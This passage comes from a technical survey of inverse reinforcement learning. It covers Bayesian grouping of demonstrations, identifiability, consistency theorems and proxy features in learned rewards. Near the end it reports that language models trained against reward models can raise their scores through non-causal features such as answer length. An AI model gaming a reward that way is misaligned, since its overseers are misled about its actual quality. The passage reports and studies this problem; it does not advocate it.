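- joins an existing group of n trajectories with probability n / (M + α);
- starts a new group with probability α / (M + α) and draws that group's reward from the base distribution.

Suppose nine evenings form one group of seven and one of two, and α = 1. The tenth evening joins the larger group with probability 0.7, joins the smaller with probability 0.2, and starts a new group with probability 0.1. Statisticians call this rule the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who prefer crowded tables.

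Within each group, Choi and Kim use the Boltzmann model and a weighted sum of supplied features. Their sampler repeats two steps:

1. For each trajectory, propose a group according to the odds above. Accept or reject the move by comparing how well the new and old rewards explain the trajectory, as BNP-FIRL does for new composites.
2. For each group, propose a small change to its reward, partly random and partly in the direction that raises the posterior probability. Accept or reject it by a similar rule.

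One test of the method used three simulated drivers: one who drove fast in the left lane, one who drove fast in the right lane, and one who drove slowly and liked to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories. Averaged over ten data sets, the method found 3.1 or 3.3 groups, depending on the prior, and its expected value difference was about 0.35. Learning a separate reward from each trajectory gave 0.52. The older clustering method gave 0.89 with a limit of six groups and 4.53 with a limit of three, the correct number, because it tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Grouping helps only when there is enough data, though. In a grid test with few trajectories per demonstrator, the groups were unreliable and the method did about as well as learning from each trajectory separately.

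Another test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with three trajectories from each of four players who had different styles. The method returned five groups. It put one of the coin collector's trajectories with the expert's and split the enemy killer's three between two groups. Both of those groups' rewards favour killing enemies and penalise collecting coins, so the split seems unnecessary.

The input here included coins and enemies but not the player's identity, which the right weights depended on. Player identity is therefore an absent feature, and the inferred labels mostly recovered it. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the approach to deep neural networks, again with an unknown number of rewards and unlabeled demonstrations.

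Methods that learn "latent features" don't always recover features missing from the input. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (Hahn and Zoubir, 2017) uses an Indian buffet process to find hidden features that determine a driver's actions. But those features are components of the observed state, so inferring them from the input gives the learner no information about anything outside it.

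### Sorting trajectories in 2026

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) built on Choi and Kim's model and spread the computation over several processors. They tested it on a 10 by 10 Objectworld with two types of demonstrator, each supplying ten trajectories of 20 steps. One type likes being near red objects and dislikes being near blue ones, and the other has the opposite preferences.

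On a single processor, the sampler sorted all 20 trajectories correctly after 500 passes. This gives an adjusted Rand index of 1, where chance would give 0. Maximum entropy scored 0, but so would any method that learns only one reward.

The rewards were recovered less accurately than the groups. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled the true and learned weights to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which averaged 1.355. Two vectors of length 1 at that distance are about 85 degrees apart, and 90 degrees would mean they were unrelated. The single maximum entropy reward had a smaller error, 1.194, though they caution that the two figures measure different things. They also describe the weights on red and blue as accurately recovered, which is hard to reconcile with an average distance of 1.355. The learned rewards may still predict behaviour well, but finding the correct groups clearly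 doesn't guarantee that the rewards are correct.

Adding a third type, who likes black objects and dislikes green ones, lowered the index to 0.58. The grid contained no blue objects, so the "blue-lover" was only avoiding red. On another grid, which had red, blue and black objects, the index was 0.48. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the types' paths overlapped too much. The paper reports that the sampler found three groups in all runs, but also reports that on the second grid it found three only briefly and kept merging two of them.

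The parallel version was faster but much less accurate. With eight processors it ran 4.79 times as fast, while the index fell from 0.800 to 0.140. With 16, the index was 0.035. Each processor adjusted its own copy of each reward, and the program treated two copies as different groups if they differed by more than a millionth. Katupilla and Lakshminath reasonably regard this as a fault in the merging step that they could fix without changing the model.

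### One sleeper, several rounds

In the caretaker example, suppose that the robot passes the wall several times each evening. Either somebody is asleep behind it for the whole evening or nobody is. As before, the path is worth 0 or −2, the detour is worth −1, and the caretaker follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

With one choice per evening, all a learner can observe is that the caretaker takes the path 68.5% of the time. Many different worlds produce that figure, and repeated choices on the same evening help to separate them:

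| World | Path on one round | Path on both of two rounds | Path on all of three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path worth −0.22 every evening | 68.5% | 46.9% | 32.1% |
| Path worth 0, but −2 on 10% of evenings | 68.5% | 48.8% | 35.4% |
| Path worth 0, but −20 on 6.3% of evenings | 68.5% | 50.1% | 36.6% |
| Path worth 0.54 on half the evenings and −0.81 on the rest | 68.5% | 48.8% | 36.1% |

Two rounds per evening distinguish most of these worlds, but the second and fourth rows still agree. Three rounds distinguish all four.

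A learner with a label for each evening can use this information. In the second world, each path multiplies the odds that nobody is asleep by e (about 2.7), and each detour divides them by e. An evening with eight paths and two detours is therefore about 400 times as probable if nobody is asleep. With ten rounds per evening and enough evenings, the learner can sort most evenings correctly and arrive at values near 0 and −2.

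Unlike the unlabelled learner's −0.22, these values don't depend on how often somebody sleeps there. If the labelled learner is told that the second group now makes up 90% of evenings, it can calculate that the path is worth −1.8 on average and take the detour.

The improvement is limited even when the sleeper stays in one place all evening. If waking someone is so bad that the caretaker almost never takes the path on those evenings, the learner can identify the group but not the size of its penalty.

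Labels on trajectories also do not help with the archive strip. The robot crosses ordinary floor and approaches the strip in the same trajectory, so both parts have the same label. Among trajectories with the same label, the reward is again a function of "wet" and "narrow" alone, so it cannot express an absent feature.

Now suppose that each round has its own independent 10% chance of a sleeper. The absent feature has the same effect on each choice as before, but every evening now contains the same mixture of conditions. The probabilities match the top row of the table exactly, and one group with a value of −0.22 fits as well as possible.

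The robot also has trouble on a new evening. Choi and Kim estimate the reward for a new trajectory from the demonstrator's actions in that trajectory, which a robot acting on its own doesn't have. It can use only the past frequencies, 90% of evenings in one group and 10% in the other, so it values the path at −0.2 and takes it. If it first saw the caretaker take three detours in a row, the probability that somebody is asleep would rise from 10% to 69%, and the robot should then take the detour as well.

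### A label for every step

If conditions change during a trajectory, one remedy is to label each step. Michini and How did this in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), but their aim was to explain a complicated demonstration as a handful of simple ones. Each label stands for a *subgoal*, a reward that is positive at one state, or at one combination of feature values, and zero everywhere else. The Chinese restaurant process again leaves the number of groups open, but it now groups single state-action pairs. To save computation, Michini and How consider only subgoals that the demonstrator reached.

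In Michini and How's most interesting experiment, an agent on a 20 by 20 grid visits three places in turn and then returns to its starting point. Their method found all four subgoals, including the starting point, while three methods that look for a single reward failed to converge on one that predicted the agent's actions. The agent's next goal depends on where it has already been, which the state doesn't record. The agent's history is therefore a missing feature, and the step labels make up for it when the learner explains the recorded steps.

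Prediction is harder because the model ignores the order of the steps. It can learn that the agent had four subgoals but not that one follows another. To predict an action in a new state, Michini and How choose the most probable subgoal label after summing over the possible actions. If the sum weights each action by its probability, only the prior odds remain, so the method chooses the subgoal with the most recorded steps in every state. They also suggest following the subgoals in their demonstrated order. This makes sense for repeating the same tour, but not for deciding whether somebody is asleep tonight.

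Step labels work in this experiment largely because the rewards are simple. A subgoal has to explain the agent's direction of travel at many places, which lets the learner tell subgoals apart. If each crossing beside the wall had its own label and the rewards could be anything, the learner could put the paths in one group and the detours in another, which would only describe the choices again.

### Counting the groups

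Michini and How prove that if their model generated the demonstrations, a long enough run of their sampler finds the labels and subgoals with the highest posterior probability. The theorem doesn't show that more demonstrations lead to the true labels and subgoals.

Miller and Harrison showed in 2013 that a Dirichlet process mixture can fail to converge to the true number of groups, even with unlimited data. In their simplest example, every observation comes from the same bell curve, so there is only one group, yet the posterior probability of one group falls to zero as data accumulate.

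The prior helps to explain why. For M trajectories, the expected number of groups before seeing any behaviour is

α ( 1/α + 1/(α + 1) + … + 1/(α + M − 1) ).

Katupilla and Lakshminath used α = 5, so the expected number of groups before fitting is about 8.5 for 20 trajectories and 30 for 2,000. Fitting the data can remove most of these, but an extra group with few members and nearly the same reward as a large one hardly worsens the fit, so the model can predict well even with too many groups.

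Miller and Harrison did not study rewards, so their proof does not settle whether the group count is reliable in Choi and Kim's model. But that model uses the same grouping prior, and the experiments give no reason to trust the count. The *Mario Bros* experiment produced five groups for four players. When Katupilla and Lakshminath stopped their sampler after 300 passes, it produced three or four groups for two types of demonstrator at every setting of α from 1 to 10. They attribute this to stopping too early, and they may well be right. Either way, the number of groups is weak evidence of how many kinds of demonstrator there were, or how many values a missing feature takes.

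### When repeated choices identify hidden types

Economists face a similar problem when they study repeated choices by people who differ in ways the data do not record. They usually assume a fixed number of hidden *types*, each with its own choice probabilities, and ask whether the choices determine those probabilities. The table of worlds above shows why several choices per person matter.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, gave conditions for more general cases. In a simple one, a person's type affects their choices but not how their circumstances change. Three periods are then enough, provided that

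- the observed circumstances take at least as many values as there are types;
- changes in circumstances affect the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways.

If each observation also depends on the previous one, they require at least six periods and a stationary first-order Markov process, meaning one whose transition probabilities stay the same over time.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in the six-period result. Its proof treats each observed value separately and recovers the types in an arbitrary order each time. The type listed first after a path may be the type listed second after a detour, so an economist can't put together the complete behaviour of either type. Higgins and Jochmans closed the gap and needed only four periods. Their conditions are as follows:

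- For each observed value x, take the table of probabilities for what comes just before and just after x. Its rank, the number of independent rows, must equal the number of types. In particular, no type's distribution over the next value may be a weighted combination of the other types' distributions.
- For each x and each pair of types, some sequence of steps from x back to x must have a different probability for the two types.
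- There must be one value that every type can connect to each other value, by a sequence of steps in one direction or the other that has positive probability for every type.

The caretaker meets these conditions with four rounds per evening if the sleeper stays all evening. Paths and detours both have positive probability on either kind of evening, and their probabilities differ between the two kinds. The number of evenings required also seems manageable. Higgins and Jochmans simulated 500 sequences of four yes/no choices from two types and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. For a true probability of 0.8, the estimates averaged 0.794 with a standard deviation of 0.058.

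*Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables* (Hu and Shum, 2012) allows the hidden variable to change over time. Their examples are a firm's productivity and a shopper's beliefs about different brands. The hidden and observed variables together must follow a Markov process. Five periods of data are then enough to identify how both evolve, or four if the process is stationary.

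Further conditions apply. For variables with finitely many values, Higgins and Jochmans list these among them:

- the observed variable has as many values as the hidden one;
- every type can reach certain values from certain others, with sufficiently different probabilities;
- the economist knows in advance how the types rank on some measure, such as the average outcome.

This kind of model could suit a sleeper who wakes up halfway through the evening, because the earlier and later rounds both carry information about the current one. It doesn't help if the sleeper comes and goes independently from round to round, because the other rounds then carry no information about the current one and the rank condition fails.

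Neither Choi and Kim nor Katupilla and Lakshminath state these conditions or check whether their inverse reinforcement learning methods meet them. Their model has the right form, since the label is constant within each trajectory, the trajectories have 20 to 40 steps in the grid tests, and the Boltzmann model gives every action a positive probability. But the rank condition also depends on the map and the rewards. It fails if all groups behave the same way around some state, or if the trajectories never reach that state.

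Checking the condition directly would take far more data than these experiments had. Choi and Kim's grid has 64 states and four actions, so each observation has 256 possible values and a sequence of three has almost 17 million conceivable values. The reward model and the known transition probabilities greatly restrict what can happen, so identification may be possible under weaker conditions, but neither paper proves this. The theorems don't cover Michini and How's method, because it ignores the order of the steps and labels each step separately.

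Even when the theorems apply, they identify choice probabilities, not rewards. Turning those probabilities into a reward requires a behavioural model, and several rewards may still fit. Identification also assumes unlimited data. In Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiment, the three types had different tastes, but 30 trajectories were not enough to tell them apart.

### Labels without meanings

A theorem of this kind recovers the types only up to a renumbering, since swapping two labels changes nothing observable. The learner can find a group of evenings when the caretaker avoids the path, but it can't tell from the group's label that somebody was asleep. A colleague who dislikes narrow corridors might have taken those shifts. If the colleague makes the same choices, equally often, as the caretaker does when somebody is asleep nearby, their evenings belong to the same group, and more demonstrations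 of the same kind won't separate them.

Choi and Kim could name the groups in *Mario Bros* because they knew how each player liked to play. Hu and Shum's ranking condition also gives the types some meaning, but the ranking has to come from a source other than the choices. The robot likewise needs someone to explain what the label stands for and a way to find out which label applies tonight.

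## What is guaranteed when the true reward lies in the class

Suppose now that the input omits nothing. The caretaker cares only about whether a tile is wet, whether it is narrow, and how far it is from the archive door. The robot's input records all three, and the reward class contains the caretaker's true reward. The problem is then realizable, but a learner can still fail. Three further properties matter:

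- consistency, meaning that the estimated reward converges to the true one as demonstrations accumulate;
- identifiability, meaning that different rewards in the class produce different behaviour, so demonstrations can tell them apart;
- low loss, meaning a small expected value difference in the building where the robot will work.

A method can have one of these without the others. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, matches the demonstrator's feature totals, so it loses little reward even if its weights are wrong. A reward can also be identifiable even if the learner's search gets stuck at a worse one.

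### Consistency when there is only one choice to make

The best-understood case involves no planning. Each evening the caretaker chooses between a path and a detour worth −1, and the path's value v(x) depends on its distance x from the archive door. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the probability of taking the path is H(v(x) + 1), where H(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Estimating how the probability of a yes/no outcome like this one depends on an input is called binary regression.

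Ghosal and Roy (2006), in *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression*, put a Gaussian-process prior on η in the model p(x) = H(η(x)). They proved that for every ε > 0,

Π( ∫ |p(x) − p₀(x)| dQ(x) > ε | data ) → 0,

where Π is the posterior probability, p₀ the true choice probability and Q the distribution of the inputs. The main conditions are:

- the inputs lie in a bounded region;
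- sums of kernel functions can approximate the true η as closely as one likes, at every input;
- the kernel is smooth enough, which for d inputs means at least d + 3 derivatives in the most favourable case;
- the prior on the kernel's length scale covers every positive value but gives very little probability to extremely short scales.

The Gaussian kernel has derivatives of every order, so it is smooth enough. Because H is known and strictly increasing, a learner that knows the choice probability at a given distance can calculate the path's value there. A Gaussian process therefore converges to the caretaker's reward in this simple setting.

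The integral weights each input by how often it occurs, so if no path in the data passes within two metres of the archive door, the theorem guarantees nothing about the reward there.

The theorem also doesn't require a complete input, so convergence is not evidence that the input was complete. If somebody is asleep on random evenings and the input doesn't record it, the caretaker still takes the path on a fixed share of the evenings at each distance, so p₀ exists and every condition can hold. The posterior then converges to a blend of the two kinds of evening, like the −0.22 in the earlier example.

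How fast does the posterior converge? van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008), in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors*, answered this for binary outcomes, for ordinary regression with noisy measurements, and for some other problems. Since Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero, the posterior can be consistent only if the truth lies in the prior's support. When it does, the posterior concentrates within a distance of order ε_n of the truth, for any sequence ε_n that shrinks to zero and satisfies φ(ε_n) ≤ nε_n², where

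φ(ε) = inf{ ‖h‖²_K : ‖h − w₀‖ < ε } − log P(‖W‖ < ε).

Here w₀ is the true function, W is a random function drawn from the prior, and ‖h‖_K measures how complicated h is under the kernel. The first term is large if only complicated functions come within ε of w₀. The second is large if the prior seldom produces a function within ε of zero. Together they measure how little probability the prior puts near w₀.

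For one input between 0 and 1, a prior whose smoothness α matches that of the true function gives ε_n = n^(−α/(2α+1)). No method can beat this rate for the hardest functions of that smoothness. With α = 2, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data. A learner with a poorly matched prior still converges, but slowly. For example, Brownian motion, a much rougher prior, gives a rate of only n^(−1/4) however smooth the true function is, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

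A rule with a sharp cutoff, such as "keep two metres from the archive door", violates Ghosal and Roy's approximation condition, because sums of continuous kernel functions can't be close to a jump at every input. When H is the logistic function above, van der Vaart and van Zanten measure closeness on average. Smooth functions can approximate a jump in that sense, so their theorem can cover such a rule.

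### Where GPIRL departs from the conditions

GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method of Levine and colleagues, uses the same kind of prior, but these theorems don't apply to it, for several reasons.

The theorems describe the whole posterior, but GPIRL returns only the reward with the highest score and ignores the variance between inducing points. In a distribution over many variables, the point of highest density can lie far from most of the probability.

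GPIRL may also fail to find that point. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the likelihood of the demonstrated actions is generally not a convex function of the reward when transitions are random, so a search can stop at a local peak. Transitions in Objectworld, GPIRL's main test, are random. Matching average rewards instead of maximising the likelihood gives a convex problem, and the two approaches coincide when transitions are deterministic.

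The most basic difference from regression is that GPIRL learns about rewards only through planning. In regression, a measurement at x is direct evidence about the function at x. In GPIRL, an action is evidence about Q(s, a) − V(s), which combines the rewards of all the states the demonstrator might visit later. The proofs require functions that are far apart to predict noticeably different data. Rewards in a decision process can violate this requirement, because very different rewards may lead to the same actions.

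GPIRL's prior is also unsuitable. Ghosal and Roy's result requires large relevance weights, and hence very short length scales, to have a tiny probability. GPIRL's penalty −log(Λ_k + 1) on each relevance weight corresponds to a density proportional to 1/(Λ_k + 1), which decreases so slowly at large values that its integral is infinite.

GPIRL may still converge, because these conditions are mostly sufficient but not necessary, apart from the requirement that the truth lie in the prior's support. The problem is also easier on a map with finitely many tiles, since there are only finitely many reward values to learn. If each whole demonstration counts as one observation, Berk's theorem then suggests that a full Bayesian posterior would concentrate on the set of rewards that best predict the demonstrator's behaviour. If the problem is realizable, this set contains the true reward and every other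 reward that predicts the same behaviour.

This difficulty remains even when the optimisation problem is convex and a computer can solve it reliably. In the simplest model of Qiao and Beling, the demonstrator always acts optimally and the prior on the table of rewards is Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ. The most probable reward minimises ½(r − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − m), subject to linear constraints that make the demonstrated actions optimal. Once the demonstrations have shown the action in every state, further demonstrations add no constraints, so the posterior stops changing. If m is zero, the solution is the trivial reward of zero everywhere, or as close to it as the constraints allow.

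### Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning itself

The sharpest recent results are for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume n independent demonstrations and bounded features, and they count errors in the weights more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more. For large n, the expected squared error is about d\*/n, where d\* is an effective number of features. In a realizable problem with deterministic transitions, d\* is the actual number of features times the temperature of the noise in the demonstrator's choices, and no method can improve on the 1/n rate in that setting. Earlier guarantees for the quality of the fit improved only with the square root of n.

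Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem also covers misspecified problems, where the true reward lies outside the class. The divergence between the demonstrator's paths and the learner's is at most a constant times the divergence for the best reward in the class, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. More data shrinks only the second term. They leave more general reward classes, which would include Gaussian processes, to future work.

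A theorem for flexible classes does exist, at the price of an extra assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) treats rewards r(s, a) that depend on the action too. It requires the user to specify the average reward of the actions in each state, for instance by declaring that doing nothing is worth zero. The method then

1. trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action probabilities;
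2. uses repeated regressions to estimate the long-run value of each action, treating the logarithms of those probabilities as rewards;
3. adjusts the result to give the specified average in each state.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error in the recovered reward is at most

(√C / (1 − γ)) · ( ε + √(d₁/n) + √(d₂/(pn)) ).

Here n is the number of recorded steps, d₁ and d₂ measure how complicated the regression and classification models are, and ε is the error that remains because the regression model can't represent every function it needs to. C measures how well the data cover the relevant states and actions, and p is the lowest probability with which the demonstrator takes any action. If the demonstrator takes some action only 1% of the time, the last term is ten times as large as it would be without p. The guarantee is therefore weaker for demonstrators who rarely make mistakes,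 since they provide little evidence about the actions they avoid.

The theorem doesn't depend on a particular kind of model, so a kernel method could perform the regressions. But the theorem requires the complete state as input, and the recovered reward is the true one only if the specified averages are correct. In a simulated test with 2,500 trajectories and a commonly chosen reference action, the recovered reward had a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward.

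Other recent papers have "consistency" or "convergence" results of a different kind. Anahtarci and colleagues describe their kernel method for mean-field games as theoretically consistent, but support this by proving that the likelihood is a smooth function of the reward. Smoothness makes the likelihood easier to maximise, but it doesn't imply that the reward that maximises it approaches the true one. Alkır and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to the kernel's function space. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data and polynomials of unlimited degree, the value of the learner's objective converges to its optimum, which several different rewards could reach.

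For neural networks, *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) argues that two earlier convergence results for a popular imitation method show only that the learned policy is on average indistinguishable from the expert's and don't address the expert's reward. None of these theorems covers GPIRL or BNP-FIRL, so the evidence that those methods find the right reward is still experimental.

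### Rewards that no behaviour can distinguish

Even unlimited data from a perfect Boltzmann demonstrator leaves some rewards indistinguishable. Take any function c that gives each state a number and define

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ E[ c(s′) | s, a ],

where s′ is the next state. This change is called *potential shaping*, and it leaves every choice probability the same.

Suppose γ = 0.9, and let c be 10 on one tile, B, and 0 elsewhere. Under the new reward, the robot loses 9 for stepping onto B and gains 10 for its next step off it. The gain comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the two cancel. Staying on B doesn't help, since each step there adds 1, which exactly offsets the delay in receiving the 10. If the robot starts on B, it gains 10 whatever it does. The reward table looks quite different, but every comparison between plans is unchanged.

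*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, in the entropy-regularised problem, all rewards that explain the behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and discount factor stay fixed. The expected value difference in the training building is therefore zero, even if the learner has picked a reward other than the true one.

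The cancellation depends on the transitions. Suppose stepping east from tile A leads to B in the training building, so the learned table records an extra −9 for that step. If someone then waxes the floor and the same step carries the robot past B, the robot still receives the −9 but never collects the 10 that offset it, so it may avoid a harmless step.

Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state in which an action ends, and found that different rewards can then produce the same behaviour because they have the same average. Suppose a step lands on tile C or tile D with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either tile produces the same behaviour as a reward of 2 for C and 0 for D, since both average 1. If the step is changed so that it always ends on D, the first reward function still gives 1 but the second gives 0. Skalse and Abate conclude that this ambiguity is harmless in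 the training environment, but that the learned reward may not transfer to an environment with different transitions. They consider this less important for imitation than for finding out what somebody wants, since an imitator doesn't need to know the person's true intentions.

Choices also don't reveal the scale of the reward if the noise level is unknown. If the caretaker's rewards and the noise level both doubled, the caretaker would behave identically. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but without it the learner can't determine how much, in absolute terms, the caretaker minds waking somebody.

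### When a larger class adds ambiguity

Enlarging a class can make rewards harder to identify. This happens when an added reward predicts the same behaviour as one already in the class.

On a floor with 1,000 tiles, suppose the caretaker has five actions, which are to step in one of four directions or stay put. The five choice probabilities on a tile add up to one, so a complete record of the caretaker's behaviour gives 4 independent numbers per tile, or 4,000 in all. A reward that depends only on the tile has 1,000 unknowns, while one that depends on the tile and the action has 5,000. The 1,000 unknowns in excess of the 4,000 numbers are exactly the free values c(s) in potential shaping.

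When each tile has one reward and movement is deterministic, very little shaping is possible, because c(s) − γE[c(s′)] must be the same for every action on a tile. Since the robot can either stay or move to a neighbour, c must be equal on neighbouring tiles, and therefore on the whole connected floor. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant added to every tile. A Gaussian process over tile features can thus replace a weighted sum without adding ambiguity on the training map, if the demonstrations cover that map well.

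Letting the reward depend freely on the action is a much bigger change, because the reward r(s, a) = log P(a | s), where P is the demonstrator's own choice probabilities, then explains any behaviour in which every action has nonzero probability. In the example with the sleeper, the path gets a reward of log 0.685 = −0.38 and the detour gets log 0.315 = −1.16. These rewards fit the caretaker's choices perfectly without representing any reason for them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the class consists of all such log-probabilities, inverse reinforcement learning becomes equivalent to behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy the demonstrator's actions.

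Even if the reward is identifiable on the training map, it may not be determined elsewhere. Suppose all the narrow tiles in the caretaker's building are dry. A weighted sum learned there predicts the reward of wet, narrow tiles in other buildings by adding the two weights, which may be wrong if the true reward isn't additive. A class that contains every function of "wet" and "narrow" avoids that error, but it has a separate value for the combination, and the data don't constrain it. The estimate then depends on the prior, so a Gaussian process bases it on similar tiles and BNP-FIRL on simple formulas.

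When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two sets of weights produce the same behaviour if and only if multiplying their difference by the matrix of second derivatives of the learner's loss gives zero. A designer can use this test to check whether adding a feature has introduced weights that the demonstrations can't determine. Passing the test doesn't guarantee fast learning. For finite problems, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a minimum effect on the loss for every change in the weights that behaviour can reveal. This minimum is proportional to the probability of the rarest reachable combination of state and action, so a preference that matters only in rarely visited states may take a very long time to learn.

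### Raw observations and the proxies in them

One way to avoid omitting a feature is to give the learner raw observations, such as camera images and sound. If these observations determine where the strip is and whether somebody is asleep, a sufficiently flexible function of them can compute the true reward.

But the same recordings determine many other things, such as the colour of the doormat and whether the corridor light is on. If the doormat at the archive is the only red one in the building, a reward that penalises red doormats fits the demonstrations as well as one that penalises the archive strip, and no amount of data from that building can separate the two. If a few other doors also have red mats, enough data will separate them, but a learner with limited data may still choose the reward that penalises red mats.

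*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known example from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. The paper calls the same kind of mistake in a learned reward *reward confusion*.

#### Robots that scored well on the test set

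Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this systematically with three simulated robots. One moves the tip of an arm to a target, one feeds a person with a spoon, and one scratches an itch on a person's arm. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train an expert on a known true reward, then add varying amounts of noise to its actions to get good and bad trajectories.
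2. Label pairs of trajectories according to which has the higher true reward. The largest training set had 52,326 pairs, which is the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form.
3. Train a neural network to give the preferred trajectory of each pair a higher total reward. The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units.
4. Train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and measure its success by the true one.

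The learner received comparisons instead of demonstrations, but the lesson about inputs still applies. In the main experiment, Tien and colleagues extended the robots' observations to include everything needed to compute the true reward. Test accuracy in the table is the share of 1,770 new pairs that the learned reward ranked correctly. The last two columns give each policy's total under the learned reward.

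| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's total for its own policy | Learned reward's total for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The learned rewards ranked new pairs well, but the policies trained on them were bad. The last two columns show that training found behaviour that scores much higher under the learned reward than competent behaviour does, so a failure of policy training doesn't explain the bad policies.

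Almost every trajectory in the feeding robot's training data approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the distance did. The network relied on the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data.

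Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot's performance, which fell almost in proportion to the number that remained. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, whose proxy was part of a relevant input. Adding every available measurement to avoid omissions is therefore risky, but deleting the irrelevant ones doesn't always solve the problem.

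These results are compatible with the consistency theorems, which weight errors by how often each input occurs in the data. Training a policy on the learned reward pushes it toward inputs with high estimated reward, where the data are thin and the estimate is wrong. Tien and colleagues found that, on the states in the training data, rewards learned from noisy preferences were more accurate than rewards learned without noise, but they were less accurate on the states that the new policies visited. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse.

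#### A combination the network did not find

The scratching task again depends on a combination missing from the input, but this time the class is flexible. A successful scratch requires contact with the itch, a contact point far enough from the previous one, and a force below a limit. The input contained all of these quantities, including those from the previous moment. The network still failed to learn the motion after Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the network, removed irrelevant inputs and made the preferences perfect.

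When Tien and colleagues added one input, an indicator of whether the robot had just scratched successfully, performance improved greatly. The indicator is a function of quantities already in the input, so it gave the network no new information. A guarantee that a class can express a function is of little practical use if the learner needs help to find that function. FIRL and BNP-FIRL search explicitly for such combinations of existing inputs, but they did not test either method.

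#### Hiding the food

Tien and colleagues also withheld an input that the true reward depends on, a test that the Gaussian-process papers lack. The feeding robot's reward learner could observe the spoon and the person but not the food.

The policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time with the food visible and 4.0% of the time with it hidden. When the food was hidden, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. The learned reward gave too much weight to the observable distance. It also gave some weight to a joint angle and two parts of the action, none of which affect the true reward.

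A third policy, which also couldn't observe the food but was trained on the true reward, succeeded 99.0% of the time. So the robot could feed someone without seeing the food, and only the reward learner needed to observe it. The caretaker's sleeper is a harder case, because the robot needs the missing information to act well even if it has the right reward.

The drop from 97.3% to 4.0% is strong evidence that a flexible network doesn't make up for a missing input in this task. The size of the effect elsewhere is less clear, because the tasks are simulated, the labels are synthetic, and the figures vary a lot with the set-up. In the main experiment, for example, the feeding robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time with the food visible.

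### Reward models that read text

Most recent work on such proxies concerns language models. Developers often train these with a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human comparisons to score written responses. Its input is the full text of the prompt and the response, so it can use the response's length, style and tone, as well as much of what makes an answer good.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the information in a text into causal factors, which determine the true reward, and non-causal ones, such as length. A standard reward model can use either, so a language model trained against it can raise its score by writing longer answers. The paper's method is meant to filter out the non-causal factors, so that changing them doesn't change the score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) attributes the problem to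 limited data, which can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) isolates the difficulty in an artificial test. Each response has core features, which matter, and spurious ones, which don't, but the network receives only a fixed nonlinear mixture of the two, as 20 numbers. The core features aren't labelled, so the network has to find them in the mixture. To check whether it has, the researchers keep a response's core features, swap in another response's spurious ones, and recompute the score. If the network had found the right features, the score would barely change. The researchers can run this check because they built the data and know which features are which.

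Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove a more hopeful result in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden variables, some spurious and some not, generate the text, and show that under their assumptions the data identify the non-spurious variables even when the spurious ones are not measured. Their method reduced the influence of spurious correlations in experiments on synthetic and real data. The guarantee depends on the assumptions about how the text is generated, and a flexible reward class does not supply these. It also covers only variables that help generate the text, so it would not cover a reader's reason for preferring one answer if that reason left no trace in either text.

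## What robustness theorems say about omitted features

The theorems in the previous section mostly assume that the reward class contains the true reward. Robustness theorems describe what happens when one of a learner's assumptions is false. In inverse reinforcement learning, the false assumption is usually the behavioural model, and the theorems assume that the input and the reward class are adequate. A few results, however, concern omitted features.

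### A guarantee that needs no behavioural model

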